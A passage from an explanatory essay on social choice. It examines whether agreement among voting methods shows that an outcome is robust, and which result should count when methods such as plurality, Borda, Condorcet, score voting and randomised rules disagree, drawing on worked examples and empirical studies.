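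Both the French and American researchers acknowledge that the candidates would probably behave differently too. When about 20 percent of the vote is enough to reach a French runoff, a candidate can alienate most of the country and still advance. Under approval voting, the same candidate would have a reason to soften their platform, and might not fall as far as Le Pen did in the experiments. Sanders never faced Republican attacks in a general election campaign, which might have lowered his ratings.

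The voting method could also change who votes. When Igersheim and colleagues asked people how likely they would be to vote under each method, they reported the highest likelihood under plurality. This may only reflect familiarity, but if another method kept some people at home, the results would depend on who stayed home.

Fargo, North Dakota, adopted approval voting in 2018, and St Louis followed in 2020. Elections there can show how people fill in approval ballots when the votes count, but not whom the same voters would have chosen under plurality.

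## Does agreement across methods show that an outcome is robust?

When several voting methods give the same result, choosing a different one of them would not change it. The result could still change if two people voted differently, more people took part or the list of options were different.

People infer robustness from agreement because they can defend several methods but can't settle which is best. If all of them elect the same option, nobody can dismiss the result as a product of the counting rule. *Voting Systems for Environmental Decisions* describes the argument, made by the political scientist William Riker and others, that every voting procedure has at least one serious flaw and invites manipulation, so election results can't express a collective opinion. Agreement partly answers this, because a flaw that affects only some of the methods can't explain a result they all share.

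*Beyond league tables* (Atallah, 2026) applies this reasoning to Saudi universities, treating three international league tables as voters. It combines them by Borda count, by median rank, and by Copeland's method, which ranks options by their head-to-head results. The combined rankings were broadly similar, but in 2025 the Borda count put King Saud University first, while the other two methods put King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals first. Atallah therefore considers the top place sensitive to the method.

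Ebbinghaus (2019), in *Decision Making with Argumentation Graphs*, draws a stronger conclusion from agreement between methods. Computer science students at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf voted on how to spend €20,000 on teaching. The 142 voters approved as many of the eight proposals as they liked and ranked the ones they approved. A first choice earned 8 Borda points, a second choice 7, and so on. Borda scores and approval counts put all eight proposals in the same order, and Ebbinghaus concludes that the voters were "mostly aligned in their desires".

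### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is whether two methods elect the same winner, which requires a rule for breaking ties. Boehmer and Schaar, for example, used the same fixed order of candidates to break ties under every method, and about 5 percent of their elections had tied winners.

With more than two methods, we can measure agreement as the share of method pairs that elect the same option. Four methods make six pairs. If three methods elect one option and the fourth elects another, three of the six pairs agree. If the methods split two against two, only two pairs agree.

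Kendall's tau compares full rankings. For every pair of options, we check whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, exactly opposite rankings have −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. In the 100-voter example with four different winners, plurality ranks the options B, A, M, C and combined approval voting (CAV) ranks them M, A, C, B. Both put A and M above C, but they order the other four pairs differently, so τ is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33. The table shows τ for all the methods in that example.

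| | CAV | Score voting | MBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | −0.33 | −1 | 0 |
| CAV | | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Score voting | | | 0 |

The mean is about −0.06, close to what we would expect from four random rankings, but agreement varies widely between methods. Plurality and score voting produce exactly opposite rankings, while the mean for the three methods other than plurality is 0.33.

Kendall's tau (τ) gives every swap the same weight. CAV and the modified Borda count (MBC) have the highest τ in the table because their rankings differ only in the order of A and M. But A and M are the top two options, so the methods elect different winners. Swapping the bottom two options instead would give the same τ and leave the winner unchanged. Reporting the winners alongside τ is therefore useful.

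Another measure is the share of pairwise comparisons that match. If there are no ties, this share is (1 + τ)/2. CAV and the MBC match on five of the six pairs, or 83 percent. Unrelated rankings match on half the pairs on average, so a share of 50 percent indicates no agreement beyond chance.

### Methods that share ballots and arithmetic

Agreement between voting methods is less convincing when they count the same ballots, because the results are not independent. If some voters misread the instructions, their mistakes affect every count.

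Methods may also agree because their scores are calculated in similar ways. In the Düsseldorf vote, students approved of 3.4 proposals on average, so most of the proposals they approved were near the top of their rankings. We calculate that 87 percent of approvals earned between 5 and 8 Borda points, while students gave no points to proposals they left out. The number of approvals per proposal ranged from 35 to 105, but the average points per approval ranged only from 5.3 to 7.0. A proposal's Borda score therefore depended mainly on how many students approved of it, so the approval and Borda rankings were likely to be similar.

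Counting only first choices produces a different order. One proposal, which would have used the whole €20,000, ties for second place with 25 first choices but comes sixth on both Borda score and approvals. More than half of the students who approved of it ranked it first, but 95 of the 142 voters did not approve of it. Students disagreed about this proposal more than the match between Borda scores and approvals suggests.

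Boehmer and Schaar found a similar pattern among rules for ranked ballots. In elections without a Condorcet winner, the rules fell into two groups. Plurality, instant-runoff voting and the two-round runoff, which all use first places, tended to agree with one another. The Borda count and Copeland's method, which use the full rankings, formed the other group. A second method from the same group therefore adds less evidence than one from the other group.

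### Choosing methods that agree

Someone who chooses which methods to compare can often produce agreement. In the 100-voter example, A wins under the MBC, under the Borda count with averaging and under any Condorcet method. C wins under score voting, under the Borda count with fixed points and under approval voting if people approve of everything they rate 2 or higher. A supporter of either A or C could therefore report that three respected methods all elect their choice.

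Small choices within a method matter too. In Düsseldorf, the organisers funded proposals in order of their scores, skipping any that cost more than the remaining money, and five proposals won. Ebbinghaus found that the same five would have won if only first choices or only the top three choices had counted. If only the top two had counted, a winner with 8 votes would have lost its place to a proposal with 11, so a report that left out this count would have shown complete agreement.

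Agreement among a few methods can be enough to show that an outcome is robust if the methods differ widely. With three candidates, for example, if plurality and anti-plurality elect the same candidate, every other scoring rule does too. Agreement among ten rules that give similar points for second place would show much less.

### A unanimous result that two voters can reverse

Suppose 51 voters rate X at 4 and Y at 0, while 49 voters do the opposite. Everyone fills in the other ballots as in the 100-voter example, so each person approves of one option, disapproves of the other and ranks only their favourite.

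| Method | X | Y | X after two voters switch | Y after two voters switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 51 | 49 | 49 | 51 |
| CAV | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Score voting | 204 | 196 | 196 | 204 |
| MBC | 51 | 49 | 49 | 51 |

Agreement across methods does not show that an outcome is robust. All four methods elect X, and τ is 1 for every pair of methods. If two of X's supporters switch to Y, all four methods elect Y, and τ is still 1 for every pair.

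This electorate also shows that methods can agree when voters don't, since half of the voters want the opposite of what the other half want. Atallah's data contain a milder case, in which the three ways of combining the league tables gave broadly similar results in 2025, although the correlation between two of the tables was only 0.44.

Methods can also disagree when each result is fairly secure. In the earlier two-option example, 55 voters slightly preferred X and 45 strongly preferred Y. Plurality and the MBC elected X, while CAV and score voting elected Y. Six of the 55 would have to adopt the other group's opinions to reverse the result under plurality or the MBC. Twelve of the 45 would have to do so under CAV, and 26 under score voting. All of these results are more secure than the one in the 51–49 example, where every method agreed.

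### Options, turnout and sincerity

Comparing methods can't show whether the result depends on the list of options, because every method uses the same list. In Düsseldorf, a proposal for certification courses came second on both Borda scores and approvals but lost because it cost €20,000 and only €19,000 remained after the top proposal took €1,000. Ebbinghaus points out that a slightly lower price could have changed the outcome. At €19,000, the courses would have used up the remaining budget and displaced the other four winners. The two methods would have agreed on that result too.

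The same is true of turnout. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2026), in *Generative AI voting*, studied a 2023 vote in the Swiss town of Aarau on how to spend 50,000 francs on local projects. They removed random groups of voters and recounted the ballots by a method that funds the most popular projects the budget allows. With half the voters missing, the list of funded projects gained or lost an average of 3.6 projects in total. With 85 percent missing, the average was 4.8. Real non-voters are not a random group, so their absence could have a larger effect.

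Agreement across methods also does not show that people voted sincerely. In Alaska's 2022 special election, plurality, instant-runoff voting and the Condorcet method would all have elected Mary Peltola if more of Sarah Palin's supporters had ranked only her. The methods would have agreed because voters hid some of their preferences, even though nobody had changed their mind about the candidates.

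### Testing robustness directly

Researchers can answer some of these objections by resampling the ballots and recounting them. They usually use the bootstrap, which means drawing ballots at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the original. Some ballots appear several times and others not at all. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often each option wins under each method. If people filled in several ballots, as in the COVID-19 experiment, all the ballots from one person have to be drawn together.

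In the 51–49 example, X would win about 54 percent of the new sets, Y would win 38 percent, and the rest would be ties. The four methods would agree in every set. If there were 10,000 voters and 5,100 preferred X, X would win about 98 percent of the sets. X has 51 percent support in both cases, but the larger group gives much better evidence about the population it came from.

Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox*, used 10,000 such sets for each of 253 election surveys from 59 countries to look for majority cycles. They found one cycle in the original surveys, for Peru's 2011 presidential election, but it disappeared in 69.5 percent of the new sets. The survey on Peru's 2021 election had no cycle, yet one appeared in about 11 percent of the new sets. A single count would have made both results look more certain than they were.

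Darmann, Grundner and Klamler (2019), in *Evaluative voting or classical voting rules*, used the bootstrap to study agreement between voting rules. They compared several classical rules with various forms of score voting, using an online survey about the 2015 state election in Styria, Austria, and found a high degree of consensus. This is better evidence than one recount because it accounts for the fact that different people might have answered the survey. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) also resampled voters, 1,000 times, to check how reliable its comparisons of the rules' fairness were.

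A simpler check is to remove some of the votes at random. *Egalitarianism in the rank aggregation problem* (2014) tried both techniques and obtained very similar estimates of uncertainty. Neither can correct for a group that didn't vote, because resampling can't add opinions missing from the ballots.

The bootstrap also assumes that each ballot is accurate. To allow for mistakes, Barbaro and Kurella ran a separate test in which they randomly raised or lowered every rating by up to a tenth of the scale. The Peruvian cycle from 2011 then appeared in only 10.7 percent of cases.

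*A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) randomly changed the rankings on ballots. In artificial elections, plurality winners were the easiest to overturn. Copeland winners were the hardest, followed by Borda winners. Two methods can therefore agree on a winner who is easier to overturn under one method than under the other.

Margins show such differences, but points are hard to compare across methods. In the 51–49 example, X leads by 2 points under plurality and the MBC, by 4 under CAV and by 8 under score voting, although the same two voters could reverse every result. The number of voters who would have to change their ballots to change the result is a clearer measure, but it depends on which ballot changes we consider. A voter who moves X from first place to last lowers X's Borda score more than one who moves X to second.

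Fixing the list of methods before anyone sees the ballots stops people from leaving out those that give a different result, though it doesn't make the methods independent. The list should also specify how to treat blanks, incomplete rankings and ties, and where to put the cut-off if researchers derive approvals from ratings. These details are enough to change the winner in the 100-voter example.

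### Do consistent voters produce consistent results?

Majumdar and colleagues measured whether one person expresses the same preferences on different ballots, which is a different kind of agreement. In a survey before the Aarau vote, 3,314 people chose one of five hypothetical projects, then approved as many as they liked, and finally gave scores. The researchers also asked AI language models to fill in these ballots for the voters, based on descriptions of each person's background and opinions.

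Majumdar and colleagues measured consistency by matches of pairwise comparisons, and report an average of 97.1 percent for humans and 74.3 percent for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model since superseded. Three other models scored between 71 and 76 percent.

The human figure is partly a result of the study's design. In the actual vote, people filled in only one ballot, distributing 10 points among at least three of 33 projects. The researchers derived the other two ballots from it, taking the project with the most points as the person's single choice and treating every project with any points as approved. To compare the ballots, they converted the points in the same way, so the results were bound to match except where projects tied. Only the survey tested whether people answered consistently when they saw a new ballot.

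The AI results show that ballots can be consistent without being accurate. Averaged over the models, the match between AI and human ballots was only 28 percent in the survey and 5.7 percent in the actual vote. Llama3-8B was more consistent than the other models because it kept choosing from a small set of projects.

Voting methods can also disagree when voters are consistent. In the 100-voter example, each voter derives all four ballots from a single set of personal ratings, yet each method elects a different option. The 97.1 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how often the methods would have chosen the same projects.

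### Choosing a rule by the consistency of its own results

*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes using consistency to choose a voting rule. The idea comes partly from peer review. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two panels assess the same papers. The panels disagreed on more than half of the accepted papers, which many people took as a sign that the process was arbitrary.

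Their procedure has four steps:

1. Assign each voter at random to one of two groups.
2. Use each candidate rule to produce a ranking for both groups.
3. Count the pairs of options that the two rankings put in opposite orders, with half a point for each pair that is tied in either ranking.
4. Repeat this with new random groups and choose the rule with the lowest average.

The procedure compares each rule's ranking in one group only with the same rule's ranking in the other. Suppose a third of a large electorate ranks the options A, B, C, a third ranks them A, C, B and a third ranks them B, C, A. Plurality will almost always produce the ranking A, B, C in both groups. Under anti-plurality, which counts last places, all three options tie in the full electorate, so if A has fewer last places than B in one group, it must have more in the other. The two groups' anti-plurality rankings are therefore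 exactly opposite unless there are ties, and the procedure chooses plurality.

Berker and colleagues tested the procedure on 25 American city elections that used instant-runoff voting. In 21 of them, at least one rule gave identical rankings for both groups in all ten random splits, but it was not always the same rule. Instant-runoff voting was the least consistent rule in some of the elections. When simulated voters made random errors about a correct ranking, the most consistent rule also came closest to that ranking.

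That result supports the procedure when voters are trying to find a right answer. When they want different things, there may be no correct ranking, and consistency provides less guidance. If a million people voted in the same proportions as in the 100-voter example, each method would almost always give the same ranking in both groups, but the four methods would elect four different options. In the 51–49 example, the four methods always agree with each other, but the two groups would elect different options in about three-quarters of the splits.

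Another drawback is that moving an option up on some ballots can cause the procedure to select a different rule, which may rank that option lower. Berker and colleagues found that this is usually rare, but proved that no procedure of this kind can rule it out if the procedure treats voters equally and responds symmetrically when everyone reverses their ranking. But if a group commits to the procedure in advance, it is harder for a powerful candidate to change the rules for their own benefit.

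### What disagreement reveals

Disagreement between methods can be more informative than agreement if the margins are large enough, because the pattern of disagreement shows what kind of support each option has. On the COVID-19 question about intensive care, the methods picked different winners, but the margins were so small that the difference may be due to chance.

Ebbinghaus describes two patterns that could have appeared in Düsseldorf. A proposal with a high Borda score but few approvals would have a small group of enthusiastic supporters. If a proposal had many approvals but a low Borda score, a majority would find it acceptable but it would be the favourite of only a few voters. In the 100-voter example, the plurality winner, B, resembles the first pattern, although its group of supporters is larger, and the score voting winner, C, resembles the second because it is nobody's favourite.

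The Dutch liberal party D66 also has much broader support than its vote share suggests. In Barbaro and Kurella's data, it was the Condorcet winner in 2010, 2017 and 2021, meaning that more people preferred it to each rival than the other way round, although it received only 7, 12 and 15 percent of the vote. Head-to-head comparisons can't show whether people who preferred D66 to a rival liked it or merely disliked it less, so we would need their ratings to tell a popular second choice from a weak compromise.

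The disagreement over Saudi universities probably has a similar explanation. Unlike Copeland's method and the median, the Borda count is affected by how far ahead one university is in a single league table. King Fahd University would win under Copeland's method and the median but lose under the Borda count if two of the tables placed it slightly ahead of King Saud University and the third placed it far behind.

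## Which result should count when the methods disagree?

When voting methods disagree, a group has to decide what it wants the result to reflect. In the 100-voter example, B has the most first choices, A wins every head-to-head comparison, M has the highest net approval and C has the highest total rating. All four results are correct counts of the same opinions, so a recount can't settle which option should win.

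### Arrow's theorem

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can have every property we might want. With three or more options, no method that turns voters' rankings into a collective ranking meets all four of these conditions:

- It works whatever rankings the voters have.
- If every voter prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts that option higher.
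- No single voter always gets their way.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how each voter orders those two.

The economist Eric Maskin (2024) points out in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that nearly every method in use meets the first three conditions. The fourth, "independence of irrelevant alternatives", is the difficult one. Its main purpose is to prevent spoilers. In an example inspired by the 2016 Republican primaries, 40 percent of voters rank Trump > Kasich > Rubio, 25 percent rank Rubio > Kasich > Trump and 35 percent rank Kasich > Trump > Rubio. Trump wins under plurality, although 60 percent prefer Kasich to Trump. If Rubio's supporters moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would win with 60 percent, even though nobody had changed their mind about Kasich and Trump.

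Head-to-head majorities meet the fourth condition by definition, but they can form a cycle, so they don't always produce a ranking. The Borda count always produces a ranking but breaks the fourth condition. Suppose 45 percent of voters rank X, Z, Y and 55 percent rank Y, X, Z. With 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, X beats Y by 245 to 210 per 100 voters. If the first group ranks X, Y, Z instead, Y beats X by 255 to 245, although no voter has changed their order of X and Y.

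The theorem shows that every ranked method breaks at least one of the four conditions, but it doesn't measure how often or how badly. A dictatorship and the Borda count each break one, yet hardly anyone would call them equally bad. Majority cycles are rare in large public elections, whereas vote-splitting is a risk under plurality whenever two similar candidates run.

### Majority rule

The argument for majority rule is very strong when there are only two options. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only method that treats all voters equally, treats both options equally and always responds when a voter switches sides, so that a single switch breaks a tie. Condorcet methods apply majority rule to every pair of options.

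Foley and Maskin (2025) recommend Condorcet voting for American elections. They argue that if anyone other than the Condorcet winner takes office, a majority would have preferred the Condorcet winner. They also expect Condorcet voting to favour compromise. In the 2022 Senate race in Ohio, the Republican JD Vance beat the Democrat Tim Ryan, and the retiring senator Rob Portman, a more traditional Republican, did not run. Foley and Maskin guess that in a three-way race 46 percent would have ranked Vance first, 38 percent Ryan and 16 percent Portman. Portman would have finished last under plurality and been eliminated first under instant-runoff voting, but head to head he would have beaten Vance by 54 to 46 and Ryan by 60 to 40.

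This example also affects how we should read the recounts of real elections, in which most rules elect the same candidate. Recounts include only the candidates who ran, so if centrists stay out because they expect to lose under the existing rules, the recounts will underestimate how much a different method would change the outcome.

The obvious weakness of majority rule is that a Condorcet winner may not exist. Partha Dasgupta and Maskin addressed this in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (2008) by considering restricted sets of rankings, such as those that arise when all voters place the candidates on the same left-to-right line. Majority rule satisfies a standard list of conditions, including Arrow's fourth, on more of these sets than essentially any other method. Whenever a rival method satisfies the conditions on a set, majority rule does too. This is a good reason to prefer majority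 rule if we accept the fourth condition, but supporters of the Borda count reject that condition. The result also doesn't show how often real voters' rankings fall within these sets.

A more basic objection is that majority rule ignores how much people care. In the earlier two-option example, 55 voters slightly prefer X and 45 strongly prefer Y. Every Condorcet method elects X, however slight the 55 voters' preference is.

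### Strength of preference

Score voting and combined approval voting (CAV) elect Y in that example. Their supporters can argue that the 45 voters lose far more if X wins than the 55 lose if Y wins, and that a method should use this information when voters can provide it.

These methods also escape Arrow's theorem, because they use ratings instead of rankings. The totals for X and Y don't depend on Z, as long as people don't adjust their ratings to the options available. In the 100-voter example, C beats M under score voting by 205 to 199. Suppose A and B withdraw and everyone then gives 4 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other. M now beats C by 220 to 180. Withdrawing two losing options has reversed the order of the other two, which Arrow's fourth condition forbids.

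Adding ratings also means comparing how strongly different people prefer things, and Arrow thought such comparisons had no meaning. Maskin raises a more practical problem. We can check whether someone prefers X to Y by offering them the choice, but no similar test can reveal how strongly they prefer X. Economists sometimes measure strength of preference by asking people to choose between gambles, but the answers also depend on how much people dislike risk.

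Exaggeration makes this worse. If the 55 voters rate X at 4 and Y at 0 instead of 3 and 2, X wins under score voting by 220 to 180. Under CAV, X wins by 10 to −10 if they disapprove of Y instead of staying neutral. Maskin considers this a greater weakness than tactical ranking, because score voters have a reason to exaggerate even when there are only two options. The result is the same as under majority rule if everyone exaggerates, but if only one side does, it gains an unfair advantage.

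Few voters in the French experiments exaggerated as much as they could, but none of the ballots in those experiments counted. Score voting is probably safest in groups whose members trust each other and have little to gain from a single decision.

### Broad acceptability and the Borda count

Borda methods are meant to capture some of the same information from rankings alone. Emerson and other supporters want the winner to be an option that most people rank fairly high, even if only a few rank it first.

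Borda defended equal steps between ranks by arguing that if a voter ranks A, B, C, we have no reason to think B is closer to A than to C. Condorcet objected that the Borda count uses voters' opinions of a third candidate, Jack, to decide between Peter and Paul.

Maskin's article gives a modern version of Borda's argument. Suppose a voter values three options at 4, 3 and 0, but we don't know which option has which value. If Z ranks between X and Y, then X and Y are worth 4 and 0, a difference of 4. If Z ranks last, the difference between X and Y is 1, and if Z ranks first, it is 3. We can therefore infer something from Z's position about how strongly the voter prefers X to Y, or Y to X. Maskin proves that the expected difference is always greater when Z is in between, if we have no prior reason to treat the three options differently.

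Maskin therefore relaxes Arrow's fourth condition. The collective order of X and Y may depend on how many options each voter places between them, but on nothing else about the other options. This still rules out plurality and instant-runoff voting. In the Trump example, Rubio is never between Kasich and Trump, so moving Rubio to last place should not affect whether Kasich or Trump ranks higher.

The Borda count is the only method that meets this weaker condition together with several others that most methods meet. Those other conditions require a method to treat all voters equally and all options equally, respond to changes in voters' preferences, and avoid sudden jumps in its results when the share of voters with each ranking changes slightly. They also require that if separate groups all produce the same strict ranking, the top option in that ranking wins when the groups vote together.

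The proof assumes infinitely many voters, all with complete rankings. *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends it to finite electorates by adding a condition. The complete-rankings assumption matters more for the modified Borda count (MBC).

Relaxing the fourth condition doesn't settle the dispute between Borda and Condorcet, because there is more than one way to do it. Holliday and Pacuit (2020), in *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, relax it differently and arrive at a method called Split Cycle, which elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Choosing between the two relaxed conditions means deciding whether Jack's position should count when we compare Peter and Paul, which is much the same question that divided Borda and Condorcet.

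### Avoiding the worst option

Another argument for the Borda count is that it never elects a Condorcet loser when voters rank every option. Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein showed in 1976 that no other scoring rule can guarantee this. In *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, Doi and Nakamura (2026) asked whether a rule closer to the Borda count is at least safer than one further away.

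On average, it is. In the cited calculations for three candidates and 101 voters, plurality elects the Condorcet loser in 4.7 percent of the elections that have one. This falls to 0.5 percent if a second place is worth 0.3 of a first place, and to 0.1 percent if it is worth 0.4.

But a rule close to the Borda count can elect an option that loses to every other option head to head, even when plurality does not. Suppose ten voters rank Y, X, Z, ten rank Z, X, Y and one ranks Y, Z, X. X loses to both Y and Z by 11 to 10. If a second place is worth 0.6 of a first place, X wins with 12 points, ahead of Y with 11 and Z with 10.6. Plurality and the Borda count both elect Y. Doi and Nakamura prove that, for any two different scoring rules and any number of options above two, there are examples where the first rule fails in this way and the second does not, unless the first is the Borda count. The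 Borda count is therefore the only scoring rule that is never worse than another on this test and sometimes better.

This advantage is limited. Instant-runoff voting never elects a Condorcet loser either, because its winner has to win the final head-to-head comparison. The guarantee also doesn't hold for the MBC with incomplete rankings, as the earlier example with 14 voters shows. A Borda count can also reject an option that 55 percent of voters rank first.

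Tactical voting is the main reason Maskin favours the Borda count in one publication and Condorcet voting in the other. If we take the ballots in Alaska's 2022 special election as sincere, Nick Begich wins the Borda count. Foley and Maskin show that Mary Peltola would have won it if some of the voters who ranked her first and Begich second, amounting to 12 percent of all voters, had put Sarah Palin second instead. This would have required remarkable coordination. We calculate from their figures that the tactic fails if fewer than 11 percent of all voters use it, and elects Palin, whom these voters like least, if more than 12.5 percent do.

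Foley and Maskin propose a Condorcet method that would defeat the tactic. If there is a cycle, it eliminates the candidate who comes first in the fewest different rankings, ignoring any ranking that fewer than 4 percent of voters submit. It usually eliminates extremists first, because their supporters tend to agree on a second choice. In the Alaskan example, it would eliminate Palin, and Begich would then beat Peltola by 46 percent to 43. The method depends on voters placing the candidates roughly along one line, and Foley and Maskin chose the 4 percent threshold to fit data from Alaska and Maine.

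### A share of power for minorities

All the methods so far let a united majority get its way every time if it votes tactically. Heitzig and Simmons, in *Fair and efficient collective decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, give the example of three boys and two girls who regularly choose activities together. If the boys always agree, the girls may never get their choice.

Only a method that uses chance can give both groups a proportional share of influence over a single winner. Under Random Ballot, everyone names one option and a randomly drawn ballot decides the winner. The girls would get their way 40 percent of the time. In the 100-voter example, B would have a 45 percent chance of winning, A 31 percent and M 24 percent. C could never win, because it is nobody's favourite.

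Heitzig and Simmons designed a method called MaxParC to give compromises a better chance. Voters rate each option from 0 to 100, and each rating is a conditional promise. A voter who rates an option 30 promises to approve of it if fewer than 30 percent of voters do not. The organisers work out who approves of what, then draw one ballot at random. Among the options approved by the voter who cast that ballot, the one with the most approvals overall wins.

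Suppose our 100 voters each rate their favourite at 100, C at 1 and every other option at 0. A rating of 1 means that a voter approves of C if, and only if, everyone else does. Since all 100 voters give C this rating, C has 100 approvals and wins for certain. If one voter lowers C's rating to 0, the others no longer approve of C, and the result is the same lottery as under Random Ballot.

We can use the original ratings to estimate what this would cost each group:

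| Voters | Average value of the lottery | Value of C |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 24 | 1.89 | 2 |
| 40 | 1.80 | 2 |
| 5 | 2.28 | 3 |

Every group prefers C to the lottery, though most only slightly, so no single voter gains by breaking the agreement. The threat of a lottery lets voters agree on a compromise that most of them consider mediocre.

The main objection to MaxParC is that its result often depends partly on chance. In more than 2.5 million simulated decisions, the most likely winner had, on average, only about a 65 percent chance of winning. On a scale where 0 is a voter's least preferred option and 100 their favourite, average satisfaction was about 61, compared with about 67 under plurality, approval voting, score voting and instant-runoff voting. A small group that refuses to compromise also keeps a small chance of imposing an extreme option, so Heitzig and Simmons would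 exclude any option that violates basic rights.

They recommend the method mainly for everyday decisions, where good and bad luck even out over time. This restriction is sensible, because losing a coin toss over tonight's film is easier to accept than losing one over who governs a country. Nobody has yet tested the method in a large experiment with real voters.

### How people choose for others

In *Interpreting the Will of the People*, Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021) studied which of these principles people follow when they choose for a group. They recruited 405 students in Zurich as "social planners", who decided how to divide five online tasks among five workers. Each worker had ranked the possible divisions. The planners saw the rankings but not the tasks, so they couldn't favour tasks they liked. One planner in four made decisions for a real group, without knowing which of the rankings they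 saw were genuine.

Each planner worked through 17 sets of rankings in which common voting rules give different answers. Two of them show the conflict between a majority's favourite and a compromise particularly well:

| Workers' rankings | Chose C | Chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Three rank C, B, A and two rank A, B, C | 38% | 61% |
| Four rank C, B, A and one ranks A, B, C | 70% | 29% |

C is the majority's favourite in both cases, and B is everyone's second choice. Plurality, the Borda count and every Condorcet method elect C both times. Most planners rejected C when two workers ranked it last but accepted it when only one did.

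Ambuehl and Bernheim then looked for the rule that best matched each planner's choices. More than 60 percent of planners fitted scoring rules that give a second place more than half the value of a first place. These rules favour compromises even more than the Borda count does. Fewer than 5 percent fitted the Condorcet rule, and about 1 percent or fewer fitted plurality. The share for Condorcet methods rose to 10.6 percent when the researchers allowed for every possible way of resolving cycles. The rules described the choices well, and 42 percent of planners followed theirs in all 17 cases.

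The planners also used third options as evidence of how strongly workers felt. They generally kept their choice when the researchers made an unchosen option unavailable but left it in the rankings, but many switched when the option was also removed from the rankings. This supports Maskin's view that people consider such information relevant, though most planners departed from the Borda count that Maskin derives from that view.

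The results were similar when planners directed donations to political parties, and in general population samples from the United States and Sweden. The *American Economic Review* published the final article in 2026 as *Social Preferences over Ordinal Outcomes*.

The University of Zurich's research summary, *Choosing for others*, concludes that most voting methods do the opposite of what people consider fair, because they count what voters like most and largely ignore what they like least. That conclusion fits the low legitimacy ratings for plurality in the COVID-19 experiment. But "the opposite" is too strong, since 70 percent of planners sided with a four-to-one majority.

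The planners were also unusual in that they had no stake in the result, knew everyone's sincere ranking and judged outcomes instead of voting methods. A rule that values second places highly may suit an impartial planner but work badly in an election, where voters can insincerely rank a strong rival low. Someone who chooses a compromise for five strangers might also object to it after losing a vote.

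### Choosing the rule before the vote

Since none of these arguments is decisive, a group can at least choose its rule and announce it in full before anyone knows the ballots. Otherwise, the supporters of A, M, C and B in the 100-voter example could each demand the method that elects their option. Choosing early also strengthens Maskin's argument for the Borda count, which requires that we have no prior reason to treat the options differently. That is easier to assume before we know what the options are.

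An agreed rule gives the losers a reason to accept the result, but it doesn't make the result good. If the 100 voters had agreed on plurality, B would be the legitimate winner even though 55 of them rate it at 0. Announcing the rule also lets voters and candidates plan tactics around it, so a method that looks best on sincere ballots may perform worse in practice.

The group still needs a way to choose the rule. Ambuehl and Bernheim mention an informal vote in which 22 experts on voting theory considered 18 methods. Approval voting won, ahead of instant-runoff voting, but the experts used approval ballots, and another method might have produced a different winner.

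A majority vote on the rule could also leave minorities without protection. In Heitzig and Simmons's simulations, a majority of voters usually preferred the results of majority-based methods to those of methods that share power proportionally. Choosing the rule early helps only if people don't know which side they will be on. If the same 60 percent of a group agree on most questions, everyone already knows that majority rule will favour them.
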